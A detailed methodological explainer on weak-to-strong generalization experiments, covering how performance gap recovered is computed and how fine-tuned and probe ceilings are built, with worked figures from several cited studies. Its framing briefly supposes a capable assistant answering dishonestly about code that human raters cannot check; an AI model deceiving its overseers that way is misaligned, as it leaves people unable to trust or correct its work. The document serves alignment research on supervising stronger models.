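# Ground-truth ceilings and performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong generalization experiments

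## What a weak-to-strong experiment measures and why it needs a ceiling

A weak-to-strong experiment trains a capable AI model on labels from a less capable model, then measures how far the capable model surpasses its teacher. Researchers use it as a small-scale stand-in for the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task. This is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers usually report the result as performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the trained model's improvement over its weak teacher's score divided by the gap between that score and the ceiling. The ceiling is the score the same capable model reaches when it trains on the correct answers instead.

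Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the experiment and the performance gap recovered fraction in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Later work has largely kept both. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, starts from the same procedure and formula.

### The problem the experiment imitates

Developers have steered chat models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly. The rater would still produce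 labels, but some would be wrong, and the rater would not know which.

Weak-to-strong research belongs to a broader area called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2022 as the challenge of overseeing AI that may be better than people at most of the abilities a given job calls for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes this definition and notes that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols in production. Most research in the area tries to improve the supervision, for instance by having models criticise each other's answers. Weak-to-strong work leaves the flaws in the supervision and studies what the strong model learns from it.

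Nobody can run this experiment with human raters and a broadly superhuman model, because no such model exists yet. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

A model trained to reproduce a teacher's answers should also reproduce the teacher's mistakes, which is a reason to expect weak-to-strong training to fail. It might work because the large model may already have learned most of what the task requires, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Researchers use the term latent knowledge for what a model learned before the experiment and may not show in its answers. Getting the model to use that knowledge, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation.

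### Pretraining, fine-tuning, activations and probes

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most of a large language model's training happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then changes the weights again by training the model on a much smaller dataset for one purpose.

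Activations are the numbers that the units put out for one particular input. The activations of a layer form a long list, a vector *h*, which serves as the model's internal description of that input at that depth. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works from this description alone. The experimenter freezes the model so that no weight can change, collects *h* for many inputs, and fits a formula such as

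p(label is 1) = σ(v · h + b)

where the fitting procedure chooses the numbers *v* and *b*, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression. Alain and Bengio, who proposed such probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), were careful about what they measure: only how well a flat boundary separates the classes in a given layer. Researchers went on to find a great deal of information in activations this way, from syntactic categories to sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, caution that it takes care to decide what one may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

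An experimenter can build a fine-tuned ceiling by updating the strong model's weights on the correct answers, or a probe ceiling by fitting a linear probe to the model's frozen activations with the same answers. Fine-tuning can change the activations to suit the task, whereas a probe uses them unchanged.

### The three training runs

The experiment needs a task with a dataset of examples and their true labels. These labels are the dataset's reference answers, which most papers call "ground truth", and they can contain errors.

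The experimenter first creates the weak supervisor by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on true labels, and records its score on a test set as the weak floor, W. The supervisor then labels a batch of new examples. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. They kept examples that shared a question or premise in the same half, so that the supervisor would not label near-copies of its training examples. The labels were soft, meaning they recorded the supervisor's probabilities rather than just a yes or no.

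The experimenter then fine-tunes a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The student's score on a test set with true labels is S. With unlimited training data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy its supervisor, and S would equal W. In practice, the data are limited and training stops early, so the student can score higher than W.

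The choice of when to stop training the student affects PGR. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by checking the student against held-out weak labels. When they used true labels instead, which they call cheating, PGR was 10 percentage points higher. Judging a published PGR therefore requires checking whether true labels influenced the student's training in this or a similar way.

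The last run produces the ceiling. The experimenter takes the same large pretrained model that the student started from and trains it on true labels to get a test score, C. The aim is for the student and the ceiling model to differ only in their training labels, so that the gap between S and C reflects how much the bad labels lowered the student's score.

### Performance gap recovered

With the three scores in hand, the definition is short:

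PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on true labels. Papers report PGR as a fraction or a percentage.

A small experiment from the appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives real numbers to put in. The weak supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task is to name the object in a photograph. The strong models belong to the DINO family, which pretrained on images without any labels. Burns and colleagues froze the DINO models and fitted linear probes to their activations, once with AlexNet's labels and once with true labels, so this is a case of a probe ceiling. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly (W). The larger DINO student reached 64.2% (S), and the same model with true labels reached 74.9% (C). The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible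 18.3:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

They repeated the exercise with a less capable DINO model. That student got fewer images right (60.7%), but its PGR was higher, at about 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

This is consistent, and it shows why the ceiling is needed. A gain of 7.6 points is nearly all of the possible gain if training on true labels would have added 8 points, but only about a fifth of it if true labels would have added 40. PGR divides the actual gain by the possible gain. This also makes it possible to compare results on a chess task and a yes-or-no reading task, even though a score of 70% means quite different things on the two. However, PGR doesn't show how good the final model is. A reader who sees only the PGR cannot tell whether the model scored 60.7% or 64.2%, so a published PGR should come with W, S and C.

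PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which applies the three runs to data that change between stages of the experiment, reports negative PGR for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. PGR is above 1 when the student beats its ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), reward models trained with one method score, on average, a tenth of a point higher than the strong model trained on true labels.

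### What the 2023 experiments found

All the models in the main experiments came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures below describe how the method behaved in 2023 and are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of tasks. The first was 22 language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they converted into yes-or-no questions with balanced classes so that guessing would score 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. For this task, they used the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

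The first experiments used naive fine-tuning, which trains the student on the weak labels and adds nothing else. In nearly every pairing the student beat its supervisor. On the language tasks PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was very weak, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both student and supervisor. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. PGR can fall even if the student doesn't get worse, because a larger model can have a higher ceiling, and the fraction shrinks if S fails to keep up with C. Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chat models, gave disappointing results, with PGR about 10% and almost never above 20%.

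The best-known result of the paper comes from an addition to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss. Naive fine-tuning pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. A student that leans strongly towards "yes" where its supervisor said "no" can then keep its answer. The rounding threshold adjusts so that half of each batch counts as "yes", because the classes are balanced. The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the widest gap in the study. For smaller students it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning, and on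 some datasets it did not help.

A student that recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap still performed like an earlier generation of model. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), when a GPT-2-level supervisor trained GPT-4 with this method, the resulting model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, well above GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data.

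On chess, training a series of intermediate models, each of which labelled data for the next size up, raised PGR, especially for larger students. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations without the human preferences, and PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20%. They gave the ceiling model the same extra step. Without it, the comparison would have mixed the benefit of the extra text with the effect of the labels.

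Another experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how much PGR depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. They wrote the weak supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made it trivial to copy but left the accuracy of the weak labels unchanged. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 2023 students did well partly because they were bad at predicting their supervisors' errors. A future model trained on a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting human errors, and Burns and colleagues list this among the main ways their setup could make the results too optimistic.

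### "Everything the strong model knows"

Burns and colleagues write that the ceiling score C should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", meaning the model applies its full capabilities to the task. That phrase combines two different claims.

On the modest reading, C is a practical reference score, the one this model reaches with this training recipe and this amount of data when the labels are correct. A PGR of 0.8 then means that training on weak labels produced 80% of the improvement over the supervisor that training on true labels would have produced. This reading makes no assumption about where the improvement comes from. The comparison is equally fair whether the ceiling model had the relevant knowledge from pretraining or learned it from the true labels, provided that the two runs differ only in their labels.

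On the ambitious reading, C measures latent knowledge, and PGR is the share of the strong model's extra knowledge that a weak supervisor elicited. That is much closer to what one would want to know about a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues support this reading by arguing that a model that learned to write complicated code in pretraining should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor doesn't need to teach it a new skill. They prefer fine-tuning to prompting because prompting leads the model to continue a text as some human might, while fine-tuning, they suggest, pushes it to output what it knows, however it learned it.

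I would put more weight on the assumptions behind this reading, which are that training on true labels adds nothing the model lacked and brings out everything it had. C overstates the latent knowledge if the first is false and understates it if the second is false. Neither follows from how the ceiling is built, so both need separate tests. In the original paper, probe ceilings came out well below fine-tuned ceilings for the same models, so the two cannot both equal everything the model knows. The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) dropped the phrase from the definition. It instead compared the ceiling to "parametric knowledge", meaning what a model stores in its weights, but still described the ceiling as intuitively reflecting the model's full capabilities.

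Both readings need true labels, which exist in these experiments only because people can check the tasks, such as finding the best move in a puzzle or identifying what a photograph shows. The research is motivated by tasks on which a superhuman model produces work that no person can evaluate. Those tasks would have no true labels for training a ceiling or scoring the student. Burns and colleagues use true labels for scientific purposes and acknowledge that they checked their students against them many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

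## How to set a ceiling by fine-tuning on true labels

Most mistakes in building a fine-tuned ceiling, such as using too few labels, training too briefly or choosing a bad learning rate, make its score, C, too low. Because C appears only in the denominator of PGR, a low ceiling makes the student's result look better than it is. With W at 60%, S at 66% and C at 72%, PGR is 50%. If careless training lowers C to 70%, the same student has a PGR of 60%. Experimenters who spend much more time tuning the student than the ceiling should expect their PGR to be too high.

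Burns and colleagues list their training settings in an appendix. An epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each weight update.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the student | Half of each dataset | 50,000 puzzles | Half of the comparisons |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
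| Early stopping of the student | On held-out weak labels | None | None |

### Which examples, and how many

The ceiling model should train on the same examples as the student, with true labels in place of the supervisor's. In the usual design, these examples are the half of the data that the supervisor labelled. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines its ceiling this way in a study of mathematical reasoning.

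Adding the supervisor's half of the data, which also has true labels, would give the ceiling model twice as many examples as the student. That raises C and lowers PGR, because the gap between S and C then includes the benefit of extra data. Training the ceiling model on only some of the student's examples lowers C and raises PGR. Since C depends on the number of labels used, a paper should state that number. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the student's share of the data ranges from 3,931 comparisons in the smallest dataset to 57,698 in the largest. Even if every ceiling model in such a study uses as many labels as its student, some use almost fifteen times as many as others.

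Near-copies of test questions in the training data also raise C, because the ceiling model can memorise their true answers while the student memorises the weak labels. Keeping related examples together when separating the training and test sets prevents this. Burns and colleagues grouped examples in this way when they split their data into two halves.

For open-ended tasks, the form of the labels also affects the ceiling. Shi and colleagues trained a strong model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scored 80.36% after training on worked solutions, but only 30.93% after training on final answers alone. The supervisor's score also dropped, from 74.8% to 14.6%. If a student is trained on worked solutions, its ceiling model needs to be trained on them too.

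### How long to train, and how many weights to change

Too few epochs leave C low because the model has not finished learning the task. Too many can also leave it low, because the model starts to memorise its training examples and does worse on new ones.

The best training length for the student is often too short for the ceiling model. Weak labels contain errors, and longer training gives the student more time to learn those errors. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse well before the end of the first epoch. A model trained on true labels has no supervisor errors to learn, so it can usually train for longer. If the student does best after a third of an epoch and the experimenter trains the ceiling model for the same time, C will probably be too low.

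The remedy is to tune the ceiling's settings separately, using held-out true labels, but then the student and ceiling runs differ in more than their labels. A paper can report C twice, once with the student's settings and once with the best settings for the ceiling. If the two scores are close, the choice of settings makes little difference to PGR.

The experimenter must also decide how much of the model to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix M and learns a small correction to it:

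M′ = M + BA

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and the narrow dimension they share is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, but if the rank is too low for the task, the ceiling model cannot fit the true labels properly and C drops.

A low rank does not always hurt the student, because it can also make the supervisor's errors harder to learn. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used LoRA with rank 16 except in a test of rank 8 on students that learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. With Llama models, rank 8 slightly reduced the student's lead over its supervisor on HelpSteer3, from 1.71 to 1.49 points, but increased it on the other two datasets. With Qwen models, rank 8 made the student worse on all three. Since nobody can predict whether a lower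 rank will help or hurt the student, the safest choice is to use the same rank for student and ceiling.

### When to stop

Early stopping means keeping the version of the model that scored best on held-out examples during training. For the ceiling, those examples can have true labels, since the model is trained on true labels. The student's run simulates a setting where nobody has true labels, so early stopping there can legitimately use only held-out weak labels.

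This puts the student at a disadvantage, and on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues it lowered PGR by the 10 points already mentioned. Stopping on true labels added 15 points compared with training to the end, so stopping on weak labels added only about 5. On reward modelling, stopping on true labels added around 5 points over training to the end. The advantage of using true labels also depends on the training method. For the widest gaps between supervisor and student, stopping on true labels rather than weak ones added 15 points with naive fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, which makes the student less likely to copy errors.

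Stopping the student and ceiling runs on the same kind of labels inflates PGR, whether those labels are true or weak. If the student stops on true labels, its PGR includes gains that are impossible without them. If the ceiling stops on weak labels, the experimenter keeps the checkpoint that agrees most with a flawed supervisor, which tends to lower C.

The held-out examples used to choose a checkpoint must also be separate from the test set. The checkpoint with the best test score may have scored well partly by chance, so choosing it tends to overstate accuracy. If only the ceiling model is chosen this way, C rises and PGR falls. Burns and colleagues note that their own best-checkpoint scores may be slightly too high for this reason.

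Papers do not always make clear whether the validation set has true or weak labels. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* chose learning rates and the number of training iterations by "validation loss", which could refer to either.

### How many seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples. With a single seed, C can come out too high or too low by chance. Repeating the run with several seeds shows how much C varies, and this variation distorts the performance gap recovered more when the gap between C and W is small.

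In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the weak score W for Llama models on HelpSteer3 was 74.03% and the ceiling C was 79.34%, averaged over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points for C. The naive student had a PGR of 32%. Moving C up or down by one standard deviation changes the PGR to 30% or 35%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

For Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of replies, W was 87.97% and C was 88.05%. A student trained with the confidence loss scored 89.20%, and the reported PGR was 1,537.5%. The standard deviation of C was 0.42 points, about five times the gap between W and C. Raising C by one standard deviation would change the PGR to 246%, and lowering it by the same amount would change the PGR to −362%. More seeds would reduce the uncertainty, but a gap of 0.08 points would require a great many, so it is better to report the three scores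 and leave PGR out.

A small test set causes the same problem, and more seeds do not fix it. Shi and colleagues measured a PGR of 119.51% for one student on 500 problems from MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, and 98.52% for the same student on 5,000 problems. The ceiling rose only from 19.6% to 20.12%, but this and small shifts in W and S moved the student from above its ceiling to just below it.

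### Give the ceiling every extra step the student gets

Many papers add a step to the student's training and report that PGR went up. If the step would also have helped a model trained on true labels, the old ceiling is too low.

For example, Burns and colleagues used extra fine-tuning on conversation text for reward modelling. The text included the replies that people had ranked worst, but not the rankings, so in principle it contained no information about the true labels. This fine-tuning improved both the student and the models trained on true labels, so the ceiling model needed it too. Burns and colleagues measured a PGR gain of about 10 to 20 points against that higher ceiling.

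Suppose, for example, that W is 60%, S is 62% and C is 70%, so PGR is 20%. The extra step then raises S to 65% and C to 72%. PGR is 42% with the new ceiling, but it would be 50% if the old ceiling were kept. The additional 8 points would come from text that helps any model on this task, whatever labels it trains on later.

In the main comparison, the weak supervisor did not receive the extra step. Burns and colleagues also tested a version in which it did. This is a useful check because a better supervisor changes both W and the labels it produces.

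The mathematics experiments by Shi and colleagues match the training of the student and the ceiling model less closely. Shi and colleagues had the supervisor answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough answers agreed. After training on those, the student answered the discarded questions, and its more consistent answers went into a second round of training. The ceiling model had one round of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. On GSM8K, the best student reached a PGR of 120.5%.

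Discarding doubtful labels may be pointless when all the labels are correct, but training on a model's own solutions could plausibly help even a model that has already learned from the reference answers. Without a ceiling that includes this training, it is impossible to tell how much of the 120.5% comes from better use of weak labels. When it is unclear whether a step would raise the ceiling, the experimenter should test the ceiling with that step included.

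*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* compares four training methods against one ceiling per dataset. One of them, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its activations drift too far from those of the pretrained model. Such a penalty could also improve a reward model trained on true labels, so a fair comparison for ANCHOR needs a ceiling model trained with the same penalty.

### When training and test data come from different domains

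If the training and test examples come from different domains, there are two possible ceilings. The source-domain ceiling comes from fine-tuning the strong model on true labels from the domain in which the student trained, and the target-domain ceiling comes from fine-tuning it on true labels from the test set's domain. The gap between the student and the source-domain ceiling measures the performance lost by training on weak labels. The gap to the target-domain ceiling also includes the performance lost by training in a different domain.

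*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* separates these two costs. In this May 2026 study, the supervisor and student learn from one preference dataset and face test questions from another, with no training on the second. For a student with score S on the target test set:

C(target) − S = [C(target) − C(source)] + [C(source) − S]

All the scores in this equation are measured on the target test set. The first bracket is the loss that remains with true labels from the source domain, which averaged 5.22 points. The second bracket is the extra loss from weak labels, which averaged 1.15 points for naive fine-tuning, 1.05 for the confidence loss and 0.23 for ANCHOR. It averaged 2.83 points for SEAM, in which the strong model writes rationales and the weak model picks the final label. The naive student was therefore 6.37 points below the target-domain ceiling on average, and more than four-fifths of that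 gap would have remained with true source-domain labels.

The choice between these ceilings can change PGR a great deal. When Llama models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, W was 52.96%, the source-domain ceiling was 60.98%, and the target-domain ceiling was 72.64%. The naive student scored 54.42%, which gives a PGR of 18% with the source-domain ceiling and 7% with the target-domain ceiling. The ANCHOR student scored 61.15%, which gives 102% and 42%. So ANCHOR removed essentially all the damage from weak labels in this case, but its reward model still scored more than 11 points below one trained on the target domain.

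A source-domain ceiling can fall below the weak floor. This happened with Qwen models on the same pair of datasets, where W was 59.43% and the source-domain ceiling was 58.40%. The ANCHOR student scored 56.82%, lower than both, yet its PGR against this ceiling would be 253% because the numerator and denominator are both negative. The study reports results on new domains as differences in accuracy, which avoids this problem.

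*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, from October 2025, puts the change of domain somewhere else. The supervisor learns in one domain and then labels examples from another. The student and the ceiling model both train on those new examples, and the test examples come from the new domain as well. The ceiling is therefore a target-domain ceiling, and only the supervisor is on unfamiliar ground. (In the method as the paper describes it, the strong model trains only a linear classifier on frozen activations, so this is a probe ceiling. The point about domains applies to both kinds.)

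With this definition, a change of domain widens the gap the student has to close. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the AlexNet supervisor scored 56.3% and the ceiling was 64.0%. When the photographs contained impulse noise, which replaces random pixels, the supervisor dropped to 4.2% and the ceiling to 37.1%. The student had to recover 33 points instead of 8, with labels that were nearly all wrong. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, naive training raised accuracy from 43.8% to only 46.8%, against a ceiling of 94.8%. These low scores show how badly the supervisor coped with new data, and are weak evidence of how well a student can use labels of ordinary quality.

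The finding that PGR was negative for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption also depends on the supervisor. It uses the average PGR from two versions of the experiment. With a ready-made AlexNet, PGR was negative for 6 kinds. When the researchers retrained AlexNet's output layer first, it was negative for 14. The negative PGR for fog, one of those 14, looks like a mistake, because the paper reports a PGR of −2.75% even though the student's accuracy (14.04%) is higher than its supervisor's (13.92%). If the accuracies are right, the average PGR is negative for 10 kinds of corruption instead of 11.

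### When the true labels are wrong

True labels can be unreliable, most clearly in human preference data. In the reward-modelling task of Burns and colleagues, a label records which of two replies a person preferred, and another labeller might well have chosen the other.

Random errors in the test labels do less harm to PGR than one might expect. Suppose a fraction e of the labels in a yes-or-no task are flipped at random. A model whose real accuracy is a then has a measured accuracy of

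e + (1 − 2e) × a

This multiplies every difference between scores by 1 − 2e, which cancels out in PGR. With e at 10%, real scores of 70%, 76% and 80% for W, S and C become 66%, 70.8% and 74%, and PGR is 60% either way. But the gap between W and C narrows from 10 points to 8, so chance variation between seeds has a larger effect on PGR.

Random errors in the training labels are harder to correct for. They tend to lower C, which would raise PGR, but the supervisor also learned from true labels with the same kind of errors, so W may drop too, and the net effect depends on which model is affected more. A low ceiling does not show how noisy the labels are, since the task may be hard. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the Llama ceiling was 72.64% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 91.06% on RAIL, a dataset about harmful replies, and the scores alone cannot explain the difference. Having several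 people label the same sample of pairs would give an estimate of the noise. The paper excludes pairs whose two replies had equal scores, which is sensible as long as W, S and C are all measured on the same cleaned test set.

Systematic errors are worse, because the ceiling model can learn them and then gain points for repeating them on the test set. In RAIL, the preferred reply is the longer one in only 34% of pairs, so a model that always picked the shorter reply would be right about two-thirds of the time without judging harm. In UltraFeedback, another dataset in the same study, the preferences used as true labels come from GPT-4's evaluations rather than human judgements. A ceiling trained on them measures how well the strong model can predict GPT-4's preferences, and a student that came closer to human judgement where GPT-4 was wrong would lose points.

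## How to set a ceiling with a linear probe

A probe ceiling comes from fitting a linear probe to the strong model's frozen activations, which takes far less compute than fine-tuning the model. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, but its activation vectors have only 4,096 entries, so a probe for a yes-or-no task has 4,097 parameters to fit. The experimenter runs the model over the data once, saves the activations and can then fit hundreds of probes without running it again. Saving all 32 layers for 10,000 examples takes less than 3 gigabytes.

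### Fitting the probe

For each labelled example, the experimenter stores the vector *h* from one layer and one token position, a token being one of the word fragments that a language model processes. The fitting procedure then finds the *v* and *b* that minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖v‖²

where p = σ(v · h + b) is the probability that the probe gives to label 1, y is the true label (0 or 1), and the sum runs over the N training examples. The sum shrinks as the probe gives more probability to the correct labels. The term λ‖v‖² is a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, and λ sets its strength. The ceiling C is the probe's accuracy on test examples that the experimenter used neither for fitting nor for choosing settings.

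For preference data, the probe's formula changes slightly because each label compares two replies. Each reply gets a score, v · h, and the predicted probability that a person preferred the second reply is σ(v · h₂ − v · h₁), where the constant *b* has cancelled out.

Probes are usually trained on the last token's activations, because most language models process text from left to right and only the last token's activations can reflect the whole example. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took last-token activations from every layer of two open models, OLMo-7B and Pythia-6.9B, at hundreds of points during pretraining. For each layer, they trained a probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They mainly report results for the final layer, reasoning that it combines the context the model needs for its prediction.

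The final layer is a reasonable default, but it also has to support next-word prediction, and the task answer may be easier to read from an earlier layer. It is safer to fit a probe at every layer and choose one using held-out examples with true labels. With 32 layers and five penalty strengths, there are 160 probes, so choosing by test score would inflate C.

The penalty matters because a probe has so many weights. A linear classifier with d inputs can fit any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points all lie in one hyperplane. With 4,000 training examples and 4,096 activations, a probe without a penalty can therefore usually reach 100% accuracy on its training data even if the labels are random. C falls if λ is too small, because the probe fits chance patterns in the training data, and also if λ is too large, because the weights shrink until the probe misses real differences between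 the classes.

A value of λ from one paper may not suit another, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations and on whether the loss is a sum or an average. Rescaling each activation to the same spread, using only the training examples, removes the differences in scale. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the setting C is the inverse of the penalty strength, not the ceiling.

With a penalty, the loss has a single lowest point, so a probe trained to convergence gives the same result with every random seed. C still varies with the choice of training and test examples, and repeating the fit on several random splits measures this variation.

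### The 72, 78 and 82% results

Burns and colleagues compared probes with fine-tuning on a subset of their language tasks. With true labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuning averaged 82%. When they fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels and then fitted a probe to its new activations with true labels, the probe averaged 78%.

| Strategy | Labels for fine-tuning | Labels for the probe | Average accuracy |
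|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on weak labels | No fine-tuning | Weak | Below 72% |
| Probe on true labels | No fine-tuning | True | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels | Weak | No probe | Below 78% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then probe on true labels | Weak | True | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | True | No probe | 82% |

Burns and colleagues plotted all five strategies but gave no numbers in the text for the two that use only weak labels. They reported that each scored lower than the same method with true labels, and that fine-tuning on weak labels scored noticeably below 78%.

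They describe the combination as closing 60% of the gap between the probe and the fine-tuned model:

(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 6 / 10 = 60%

This is not a true PGR, because it uses a ceiling, 72%, in place of W, the supervisor's score. The 60% is also imprecise, since averages that round to 72, 78 and 82% could give anything from about 50% to 70%.

The 78% is a third kind of ceiling, the score of a true-label probe on a model that has already trained on weak labels. It is not a weak-to-strong result either, because obtaining it requires true labels. It would be the right ceiling for a student that first trained on weak labels and then had a probe fitted to it, also with weak labels. Burns and colleagues suggest developing methods of this kind, which would fine-tune on weak labels to make the task easier to read linearly and then extract it with a probe-based method. They cite a related finding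 in image classification and similar tasks, where models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still had activations that separated the correct classes well.

The 78% is hard to interpret as a measure of what the model knew before the experiment. The weak supervisor learned from true labels on its own half of the data, and its predictions carry some of that information to the strong model. Fine-tuning also adapts the model to the format of the questions, whatever the labels are. Fine-tuning the model on the same questions with shuffled labels before fitting the probe could separate these effects. If accuracy still rose from 72% to 78%, the weak labels would not be responsible for the increase.

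All the probes in this comparison used the activations just before the model's output layer. A probe at an earlier layer might have scored more than 72%, which would narrow the 10-point gap between probing and fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues conclude only that, for most tasks, the final activations do not represent the best solution completely linearly, and the figures support no stronger conclusion.

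### Using probes for all three runs

In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues froze every model. The supervisor was a probe on a weak model's activations, and the student and the ceiling were both probes on a strong model's activations, as in the AlexNet example.

Burns and colleagues trained the probes for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.001 and no regularization penalty. They limited overfitting only by early stopping, based on agreement with weak labels in a validation set. They do not mention an exception for the ceiling probes. If there was none, those ceilings may be too low, for the same reason that a fine-tuned ceiling may be too low when weak labels determine when training stops.

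Fine-tuning gave better scores than linear probes, but the trends were similar. Because probes were much faster to train, Burns and colleagues used them to try out ideas, and both the confidence loss and the chain of intermediate models first looked promising with probes. With fine-tuning on language tasks, the confidence loss still worked well, but the chain of intermediate models brought only small gains. Two simpler losses that push predictions away from 50% had also helped in early probe experiments, but with fine-tuning they generally did less well than the main confidence loss. So probes are useful for finding methods worth testing, but a gain in PGR with probes still needs to be checked with fine-tuning.

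Yao and colleagues fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia on weak labels and compared the students' accuracy with that of final-layer probes on the same checkpoints. Over the first 50 checkpoints, a linear fit on probe accuracy explained 44% to 90% of the variation in student accuracy, depending on the model and dataset.

They argue that probe accuracy predicts a student's success substantially better than the model's ordinary evaluation loss. That holds in three of their four comparisons. In the fourth, OLMo on helpfulness data, evaluation loss accounted for 45% of the variation and probe accuracy for 44%. Probes and students both improve early in pretraining, so some of the correlation may only reflect models getting better at everything with more pretraining.

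### Probes trained on weak labels are students

A probe trained on weak labels is a student, even if it uses the same layer, penalty and examples as the probe that sets the ceiling. EleutherAI's interpretability team tested several uses of such probes, with Llama 3 8B as the strong model and Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor. The probes used activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers.

The team used both logistic regression, with a penalty of 0.01, and k-nearest neighbours, which labels an example according to the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. In the simplest experiments, the team used the probe's predictions on the test set as the result. In others, they used the probe to clean the data before fine-tuning Llama, either by dropping the 10% of examples where the probe and the weak label disagreed most or by replacing the weak labels with the probe's predictions.

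All of these did poorly compared with fine-tuning Llama on the weak labels. The probes sometimes beat the fine-tuned student, but they did badly on many of the 21 datasets, and some PGRs were so low that the team cut them off the chart. Other layers and penalties gave no clear improvement, though middle layers did slightly better than early or late ones. This is a reason to doubt that the final layer always gives the highest probe ceiling.

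It is hard to say why the probes failed, because EleutherAI measured their PGR against a Llama model that it had fine-tuned on true labels. A low PGR could mean that the weak labels misled the probe, or that even a probe trained on true labels would do badly at layer 16. Fitting a probe on true labels would have shown which, but EleutherAI did not report one. EleutherAI also used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example, so EleutherAI's W, S and C are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

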